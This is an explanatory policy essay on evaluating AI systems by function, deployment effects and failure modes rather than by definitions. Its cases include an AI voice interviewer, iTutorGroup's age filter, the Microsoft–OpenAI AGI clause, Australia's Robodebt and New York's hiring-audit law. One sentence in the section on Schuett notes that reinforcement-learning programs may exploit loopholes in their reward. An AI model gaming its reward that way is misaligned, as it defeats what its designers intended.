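# Judging AI Systems by What They Do: Evaluation by Function, Deployment Effects and Failure Modes for Policy

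## What it means to judge an AI system by its function and effects

Governments, companies and courts have to decide how to treat software called artificial intelligence (AI), including which products need testing before release, which ones a public agency may buy, and who is responsible for any damage. Lawmakers can define AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), and attach duties to whatever fits the definition. They can also look at what a system is used for, how it affects people once it is in use, and how it fails. Legal scholars and computer scientists have argued for years that policymakers should rely more on this second kind of evidence. Their argument has weaknesses that anyone drafting a rule will soon encounter.

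PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies, had an AI voice agent named Anna interview applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment on the results. Anna is AI on any current definition. A large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, composes what Anna says, and other software turns speech into text and back. An official who stops there has applied a *definitional test*, in which a system's treatment depends on whether it belongs to a category.

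Anna interviews applicants but does not choose among them. A human recruiter reviews every interview and a standardised test score, then decides. A system's *function* is the job it does in a particular setting, whatever technique it uses. This can come to differ from its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider states for it. If a client rejected applicants on an automatic score and nobody read Anna's transcripts, Anna's function would change, but its stated purpose might not.

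A system's *deployment effect* is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make. Jabarian and Henkel made it by randomly assigning some 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, to Anna, or to a free choice between the two. In the human group, 8.70 percent of applicants received a job offer, compared with 9.73 percent in the Anna group, a relative rise of 12 percent. The Anna group was also 17 percent more likely to complete a month in the job. Much of that gain follows from the extra offers, since the advantage was only 6 percent among people who had accepted an offer. A newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired this way were no less productive. PSG's recruiters had forecast worse interviews and worse retention. The firm supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there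 after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their design in advance. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best.

A *failure mode* is a way in which a system, or the people and procedures around it, can go wrong. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they would not talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7 percent of cases. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

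iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the EEOC (2023), the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. One applicant was rejected immediately after giving her real birth date, then reapplied with a later birth date and got an interview, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

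It is unclear whether that software was AI. The Clearinghouse files it under AI-aided hiring, but the EEOC's announcement mentions only software, and a spreadsheet formula could apply a rule of this kind. Its function was far more consequential than Anna's because it rejected people without human involvement. According to the EEOC, it did exactly what the company had programmed it to do. A test based on the definition of AI would therefore cover the cautious tool but might miss the harmful one. The EEOC did not need such a test because it sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which forbids employers to discriminate by age, whatever means they use.

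### The case against "AI" as a legal term

A law's *scope rule* is the wording that decides which systems or uses it covers. The legal scholar Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that policymakers should keep the term "AI" out of this wording. Schuett derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because the EU principle of proportionality bars a measure from going further than its aim requires, or under-inclusive, because that makes the law ineffective. It should be precise and understandable to satisfy the EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute that leaves ordinary people guessing violates due process. Good legislative practice also requires it to be practicable and flexible.

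Schuett then scored the existing definitions of AI, and three substitutes for them, against the list. "Yes" in the table means that definitions of that kind meet the requirement. Schuett calls the scores necessarily subjective.

| Requirement | What it demands | "AI" | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
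| Not under-inclusive | Takes in every case that does | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer in each case | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Works for people without expert knowledge | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Takes little effort and ordinary information to apply | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

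The verdicts in the first column reflect several problems with existing definitions. A definition based on achieving goals in the world includes programs that play board games, which do not need regulation. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. A worse product therefore has a weaker claim to be AI. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which has no agreed definition either. Others refer to rational agents that take the best action, but do not specify how often an agent must do so to qualify. A court could not practically run the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, for every case.

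Schuett rates existing definitions of AI generously on flexibility. Some are decades old and still usable, but these tend to be the vague ones. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points to an influential definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which covers systems making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Systems that generate text and pictures arguably fell outside it within a few years. Definitions based on human intelligence stay usable for longer, but they are less helpful in deciding whether a particular system counts as AI. Broad definitions also cause disputes about scope. A New York City task force set up in 2017 stalled over whether "automated decision systems" included formulas in spreadsheets.

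Other researchers would rather repair the definition. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for scoring definitions of AI, with a set of test examples that a good definition should sort correctly into AI, other computing, and work from fields such as statistics. It scored proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Brazil, and none reached the grade "appropriate for regulation". The framework measures whether a definition captures all AI and nothing else, which is not what Schuett measures, so the low scores support Schuett's position less than they appear to. A definition with a perfect score would still cover the chess program and would very likely miss iTutorGroup's age rule.

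Schuett proposes starting from the risks that policymakers want to reduce and naming what causes them. The cause may be a technique, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward signals and may find loopholes in how its designers wrote the reward. It may also be an application, such as facial recognition by police, or a capability, such as physically moving things or making decisions without human involvement. As the table shows, every category used alone is under-inclusive (it misses systems that should be covered), and only applications avoid being over-inclusive (covering systems that should not be). Schuett therefore recommends combining categories, for example in a regulation that covers facial recognition systems for law enforcement based on supervised learning (training on examples labeled with the right answer).

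Every condition joined by "and" shrinks the set of systems that the law covers, which reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion, a drawback that Schuett passes over. Schuett also suggests that a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. The risks may differ, but the iTutorGroup case suggests that those of a simple system can still be serious. O'Shaughnessy gives a larger example, from 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school exams and UK regulators used decades-old statistical methods to compute grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The public row over bias ended in the resignation of senior civil servants. For harms like these, technique looks like the weakest of the three categories and application the strongest.

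General systems are harder because a machine that could do most intellectual work would have no single application to name, as Schuett concedes, and nobody knows which technique would produce it. For these systems, Schuett instead suggests that lawmakers name specific dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly, because "generality" would be as vague as "intelligence".

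### Functions need definitions too

A drafter who avoids the word "AI" still has to define whatever term replaces it. "Hiring tool" is hard to define precisely, and "high risk" is arguably worse because it depends on a forecast of effects that nobody has measured yet. If vagueness is a reason to reject "AI", it should be a reason to reject these terms too.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that policymakers should ask whether AI products work before debating whether they are fair or explainable, which requires saying what "working" means. Defining it as fitness for the intended use fails because some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Defining it as meeting the vendor's specification fails because a vendor can pick a specification too weak to solve the problem. Defining it as meeting everyone's expectations is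 too broad because it takes in nearly every ethical complaint. The paper gives up on a precise definition and catalogues failures instead. Raji, Kumar and colleagues selected 283 incidents from a public database of more than 800 and sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or inflated claims. The catalogue is useful, but it covers harm from technology that failed, so it does not cover iTutorGroup's software, which worked as built.

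Defining a system by its function lets lawmakers tie a rule to a specific harm, which the term "AI" does not. The law professors Casey and Lemley, in *You Might Be a Robot*, advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". They argue that society needs rules about unsafe driving, and that whether the car counts as a robot hardly matters. Writing about a US Senate bill on humanoid robots, Alden and Michael (2026) warn in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* that a loose definition can exempt a machine with the same vulnerabilities as a humanoid because it moves on wheels. Once the drafter has named the harm, one can assess a doubtful case by asking whether the system, in this use, could cause that harm.

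*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, defines "selection" by its effects, as filtering or assessment that "materially affects access to employment". We can tell that iTutorGroup's rule meets this definition without discussing algorithms. A program that only schedules interviews falls outside it. Anna is a borderline case because it decides nothing but gathers most of the information the recruiter relies on, and one applicant in twenty walked away from it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anna "materially" affects access to employment, but they would be arguing about whether it can keep somebody from getting a job, which is what the law is for. Debating whether Anna is intelligent would not help them answer that question.

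So the objection also applies to functional terms, but less strongly. They are less vague, and where they are vague, arguing over their meaning is productive. They also go out of date as new uses appear, which is why Schuett rates applications only "debatable" on flexibility and O'Shaughnessy wants any list of risky uses to be easy to update. Casey and Lemley would leave any remaining definitions to regulators and keep them short-lived.

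### Why the boundary has to come first

For most duties, the law cannot skip definitions and use measured effects to decide which systems it covers. The EU's highest court has held that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and they need to know before they act. PSG could not have looked up Anna's effect on retention in advance, because no one knew it before the trial. The law must also require someone to measure the effects, and it must be able to identify who that is from the first day. A workable law would first use a system's function to determine who must produce evidence, then use that evidence to decide what happens next.

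Regulating AI systems by their use has a drawback. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many functions, in places that host none of the leading developers. It found that prohibitions there address what somebody does with a system nearly four times more often than what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". A regulator may be able to accept that delay for a biased hiring tool, but for a model that could help someone make a weapon, Schuett's third category, capability, is a better basis for regulation.

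### Models, systems and the place of the test

Evaluators also have to decide whether they are judging a model or a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found the two terms badly confused. They propose that a *model* consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and that a *system* is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can determine who is liable. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material, it attributed the fault to the system they had built rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

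It also determines what a test can reveal. Anna consists of a language model, speech recognition, a synthetic voice and PSG's interview guide, and a score for the language model alone could not have predicted trouble in 7 percent of interviews. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses invented facts as an example. A general model may give a false historical date, a customer service chatbot may describe a refund policy that does not exist, and an agent with access to the accounts may pay a refund to the wrong person.

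*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, a University of Michigan white paper (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes testing in the laboratory from evaluation "in the wild". Most published testing takes place in the laboratory, where evaluators run models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can repeat the test and compare products. But developers can tune a model to the test, the questions can leak into training data, and high scores bunch together until they no longer separate good models from better ones. Evaluation in the wild means judging a system in one practical use, on the kind of data it will process there, with measures that matter to the people involved. It also means tracking how people use the output, since a draft that a doctor corrects and a decision that nobody checks have different consequences even when the text is identical.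 Evaluators can do this without putting patients at risk by running a shadowing study, in which the system produces its output alongside the real work and nobody acts on it.

Jabbour and colleagues' main example is a hospital that wants software to write after-visit summaries for patients. A benchmark compares each summary with one that a human wrote. The hospital's purchasing officer cares about clinicians' time, patients' health and running costs, and the benchmark measures none of them, so the top-scoring model may well be the wrong one to buy. They apply the same reasoning to law, arguing that policymakers should regulate the outcomes of AI systems rather than specific technologies, so that the rules stay usable as designs change.

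Jabbour and colleagues do not quite follow their own advice in the same white paper. They call for a licensing system, and for developers of "the most powerful AI systems" to demonstrate safety at the design stage, before they build anything and so before there are any outcomes to judge. A licensing system also needs a rule about who must apply, and someone would still have to define "most powerful". The two positions are compatible if regulators judge systems by outcomes in ordinary cases and draw a boundary in advance for dangers too serious to wait for, but Jabbour and colleagues do not say so.

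### Meaningful, scalable, interpretable

Three standards help people choose a method for evaluating an AI system. A method is *meaningful* if it measures what matters for the decision. This depends on *validity*, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it. A method is *scalable* if evaluators can apply it to many systems and uses with the resources they have, and *interpretable* if the decision-makers, few of whom are engineers, can use the result. Improving a method on one standard usually makes it worse on another.

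The easiest way for a labour department to check every hiring tool in its territory is to compare how often each tool advances people from different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used in the United States, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8 and it passes. The calculation is easy to repeat for many tools, and officials can understand the result without technical training. But a tool that picked names at random would also pass, given enough applicants. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on this rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. A check by sex and race alone might also have missed iTutorGroup's rule, which screened applicants by age.

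An experiment like the one on Anna is at the far end. It measures what employers and applicants care about, but it took tens of thousands of applicants to test one agent in one kind of job, and the department cannot order another for every product and update. The result is also harder to use, because offers and retention went up while review time doubled and applicants found the conversation less natural, and no formula turns that into a yes or a no. Comparing trials is harder still. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews for early-career technical jobs, found that finalists chosen with their help passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé screening. That figure is larger than Anna's 12 percent, but it does not show a greater benefit, because the two figures measure different things and résumé screening is a weaker alternative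 than a human interviewer.

Between these extremes, the department could have experts read a sample of interviews. The Singapore institute rates human evaluation as the most reliable option but warns that it does not scale easily. A language model can grade thousands of transcripts instead, though it may mark the same answer differently on different runs and may share the biases of the system under test. Vendors like to offer a single "AI match score", which is easy to read, but Zhao and Wei object that it combines separate questions: whether a person is qualified, whether they want the job, and whether the employer will reply. They propose limiting the claims that each kind of evidence can support. A good ranking score, for instance, supports a claim about the order of a list, but not about whether the facts behind the ranking are true or whether the people hired do well. None of the 40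 works they coded, a selection from the field, tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

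## Where definitions failed: the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and Robodebt

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Both companies had expert staff and a strong financial interest in getting the wording right, so the contract is a fair test of whether a definition of AGI can work as a legal trigger.

### What each version of the clause required

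When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this arrangement through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's April 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page 2019 contract uses almost the same wording, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026). The public learned of the contract's wording only when the contract became an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

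To apply that wording, someone would have to add up all economically valuable work and decide how much of it the system does better than people. Imagine an economy in which 40 programmers earn $150,000 a year each and 60 carers earn $40,000 each. A system that outperforms every programmer and no carer covers 71 percent of the work by wages but only 40 percent by number of workers. It is AGI only if work is measured by wages, and the definition does not specify which measure to use. Even the result by wages could change once the system does the programming, because the price of programming would probably fall. If it fell to $10,000 per job, programming would make up only a seventh of the value of all work, and the system would no longer qualify by that measure either.

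The other words are no easier to apply. "Outperform" could mean doing better than the average worker or the best one, and a system might be "highly autonomous" for an afternoon but need help over a month. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

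In December 2024 The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that under a 2023 agreement the companies would consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", and it is close to what the investors wanted from the contract, which was to earn their return before their rights lapsed. But the reported test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast sales, prices and costs years ahead. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit also depends on things besides the technology, such as competition, so a company with a modest product and few competitors might pass the test while a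 far more capable system failed because rivals sold something similar and kept prices low.

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay. An independent panel is a sensible response to that conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed to know what to measure. The companies had published neither the criteria nor the panel members' names, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition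 and the process remained the same.

Other terms of the October agreement were easier to check. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Limits on computing power would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration. On 27 April 2026 the companies added more terms of this kind. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported that it was.

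The companies did not explain why they dropped the clause. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cautions that nothing public shows they had found the trigger unworkable. The April agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so the clause may have been one item in a larger bargain. Still, the companies redesigned the arrangement twice within seven years, apparently without ever using it, and ended up with dates and sums of money that an accountant can check. These terms involve no evaluation of AI. That is fine for a contract about dividing revenue, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous cannot substitute dates or sums of money for an evaluation.

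### The case for a testable definition

Aguilera Briones compares several attempts to define AGI more precisely than the charter does. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" gives separate ratings for how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. It placed the leading language models of the time at its first level, "Emerging AGI". A group of 33 authors started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into distinct abilities. They defined AGI as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult and built tests for it. The AI systems they tested did well on abilities that depend on knowledge but were severely deficient in others, such as storing long-term memories. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and measures it with puzzles called ARC-AGI. The best entry in the 2025 competition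 solved 24 percent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

These results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. But higher scores would not settle the disagreement, because the three approaches measure different things. Aguilera Briones applied the competing definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the approaches of DeepMind, the 33 authors or Chollet. Under a definition based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so someone else might score them differently. Wording also made a large difference in expert surveys that the paper cites. The median forecast was 2047 for machines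 that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

The attempts are still useful. A hospital choosing software to follow patients over several months would want to know if a system is bad at storing long-term memories, whether or not the system is AGI. Precise definitions also help people notice when they are arguing about a word. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. For most buyers and regulators, the detailed results are more useful than a judgment about whether the system is AGI, which leaves out most of that detail.

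A definition also has to suit its purpose. Aguilera Briones asks whether each one is fit for adjudication, or settling whether a system qualifies. A definition for that purpose should give the same answer whoever applies it, and in a contract like Microsoft's it should rarely produce a false positive, because a mistake could cost one side billions of dollars. If a definition only triggers a precaution, such as another month of safety testing, a low threshold and a rough indicator are good enough, because a false positive does little harm and a missed danger may do a great deal. The definition based on task performance, the only one under which the claim succeeded, would have been a poor basis for ending Microsoft's rights, but it might be a reasonable basis for requiring tests.

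This is a reason to have some definition of AGI in safety policy, but a weaker one than it seems, because a model may gain a dangerous ability long before it outperforms people at most work. A rule based on that ability, as Schuett suggests, would apply sooner.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare it believed it had overpaid. The calculation was simple. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Human Services (DHS) obtained a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, DHS could raise a debt.

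But entitlement depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while off benefits, then lose the job and earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on them. Averaging the annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each. This person truthfully declared zero in each benefit fortnight but now appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, averaging implies an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total, although the person owes nothing.

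Averaging works for people with the same income all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings follow an academic year that does not match the tax year. The scheme therefore applied the method to the people for whom it was least reliable. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment, but DHS was looking for debts, so in practice the errors that mattered were those against recipients.

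Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some went without food, and some died by suicide. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In July 2023 it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme also failed as a way to save money. The overview in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "the unreality of its projected savings" and to the costs of running the scheme,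 trying to repair it and cancelling its debts.

Compensation took much longer. A settlement in 2021 did not take account of what the Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended, a federal judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government expects to make the payments before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the class action is still contesting its share.

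### Whether Robodebt was AI

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside the definition, because dividing an income by 26 and comparing two numbers is a rule of that kind. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide whether to reduce or reclaim benefits, as Robodebt did, but the list applies only to systems that meet the definition of AI. If DHS had trained a model to predict overpayments, the definition would have covered it, even if it had made fewer mistakes than Robodebt.

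Whether Robodebt counts as an AI system depends on the definition. The OECD's older definition arguably includes it, because the scheme produced decisions about debts. The 2023 revision requires inference, so it probably excludes the scheme.

The EU has good reasons for excluding simple rules from the Act. Without the exclusion, the Act might cover payroll software and tax calculators, and a written rule is much easier to inspect than a trained model. A person could have found the flaw in Robodebt's averaging by hand. Australia also did not need an AI law to stop Robodebt, which was already unlawful. These points justify leaving simple rules out of a law about the special difficulties of machine learning, but not using the term "AI" to decide which government systems need checking before they affect people's income.

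### How the scheme failed, step by step

Averaging was the first mistake. DHS had used it before Robodebt in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure reflected their actual income, according to the Commission's text as Self-Employed Australia reproduces it. Under Robodebt, DHS applied it automatically whenever a person did not supply other information that the department accepted, so not replying had the same effect as agreeing. People might not reply because they were ill, had moved house or no longer had their payslips, none of which meant they owed money.

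People who did reply also had to prove whether they owed a debt. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, told LSJ that the scheme shifted this burden to them from Centrelink, the government's welfare payments agency. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the Commission's report by Australia's financial regulator. A recipient might therefore have had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. The department was asking recipients to investigate even though it had more official powers and greater access to records.

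Compliance officers had worked on such reviews in the past. DHS now expected most cases to run entirely online, and the Commission describes this change as critical to the predicted savings. The department could not easily have restored the human checks when errors appeared, because the scheme was supposed to save money by removing them. In the example above, an officer who phoned the employer would have learned that the job ended before the benefits began.

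Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's summary. Welfare appeal tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the practice continued. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Around the same time, it settled a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, and accepted that it could not lawfully establish her debt solely by averaging tax data, according to BTW Media. Because the government agreed to the court's orders, no judge ruled on the whole scheme after a full trial.

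The same formula did far less damage when recipients had to agree to its use and officers looked at the cases. An evaluator who tested only the formula would have missed most of what changed in 2015, so the distinction between a component and the whole system matters even for software this simple. The table lists questions DHS could have asked about the system and evidence it could have collected before or soon after launch.

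| What went wrong | Question to ask | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy for fortnightly income | How often does averaging match what payslips show? | Old cases in which officers had already collected payslips |
| Silence counted as agreement | Why do people not reply? | Calls or visits to a random sample of them |
| Burden of proof on the recipient | Can an ordinary person disprove a false debt? | A small trial with volunteers who look for payslips from 2010–11 |
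| No human check in most cases | How many errors do officers catch at present? | A count of officers' corrections before the change |
| Warnings had no effect | Who must stop the scheme, and at what error rate? | A named official and a limit, both on record before launch |

The first test would have been easy. Checking a few hundred old files would have given a rough error rate, and a minister does not need technical training to understand that a certain number of every hundred debts are false. Few tests are so meaningful, inexpensive and easy to interpret. This one was possible because the system had a narrow function and every case had a correct answer that somebody could look up. Most systems are harder to check. No file shows which applicants Anna should have recommended, and a general-purpose model has too many functions to sample them all this way.

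Robodebt kept running for years while tribunals, journalists and recipients were answering the first question, so asking the right questions was not enough to stop it. Barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Commission also criticised two of the bodies that were supposed to protect the public, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The last row of the table is therefore probably the most important, because evidence about effects protects people only if someone has both the authority and a reason to act on it. DHS had a reason to continue the scheme, because it had promised savings that depended on it.

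One of the Commission's 57 recommendations was a body to monitor automated decision-making by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. "Automated decision-making" describes a function, so it covers Robodebt whether or not arithmetic counts as AI. The term is also imprecise, since officials could argue about how much human involvement stops a decision from being automated. The body's powers matter more than its exact scope. A body that could inspect schemes but not suspend them could have documented Robodebt's errors in 2016 and still been unable to prevent another three years of debt notices.

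## Hiring tools in New York City, and Colorado's rewritten AI law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. Both places had to specify how large a part software must play in a decision before the law applies, and what evidence about the software to require.

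### Which tools the New York law covers

To fall under the New York law, a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, must help to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion, and must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the detailed definitions.

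Under the condition about technique, a tool counts only if it produces a prediction or a classification, and if a computer at least partly identified the inputs and how much each one matters. A formula with weights that a person chose is therefore exempt. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study with people who carry out the audits, points out that this is true even if the person chose the weights in order to discriminate. iTutorGroup's age rule would have been exempt for this reason.

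The condition about function is broader. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that screening at any stage counts, even if a person makes the final choice. But the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés and picks whom to invite to apply, even though people who never hear about a job can be excluded as effectively as those who are rejected.

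Most of the disputes concern the tool's role. Under DCWP's rule, the role is large enough for the law to apply if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The weight test has odd results. The law applies to an employer that scores applicants on ten criteria and gives the tool 11 percent of the total and each of the others just under 10 percent. It does not apply to an employer that gives the tool 49 percent and an interview 51 percent, although the tool counts for more than four times as much there. A commenter quoted in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* asked about a score that was 90 percent interview ratings and 10 percent machine learning. That tool would be exempt too, and an applicant would have no way of knowing the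 percentages.

An employer whose tool meets all three conditions needs a new audit every year. It must post a summary on its website with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process "if available", but the employer need not offer one, so a candidate may be able to avoid the software only by not applying. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

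### What the auditor calculates

The audit produces an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the tool advances 40 of 200 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 20 percent and 30 percent, so the first group's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

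A ratio of 0.67 falls short of the four-fifths rule. Eight more selections from the larger group, making 48 of 200, would raise it to exactly 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms in its answers that an employer need not take any particular action on a bad result. The employer could publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a low ratio may help someone sue, but Local Law 144 itself penalizes only a missing audit, summary or notice.

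The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence, which 40 of the 200 applicants in one group and 30 of the 100 in the other hold. A tool that advances all the licensed applicants and no one else gets a ratio of 0.67, but so could a tool that ignores licences and marks people down for their surnames. Both would get the same audit result, though an employer would want to keep the first and scrap the second. Another comment on DCWP's draft objected more generally that an audit based only on impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups.

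The audit also does not measure a deployment effect, because it does not compare the tool's results with what would have happened without it. If human recruiters had been advancing the two groups at 15 and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.5, a tool with a ratio of 0.67 would be an improvement. *Null Compliance* notes that no law makes employers disclose the bias of human reviewers, so an applicant who reads an audit cannot tell whether a person would have been fairer. The Anna trial could answer such questions because humans interviewed one group of applicants.

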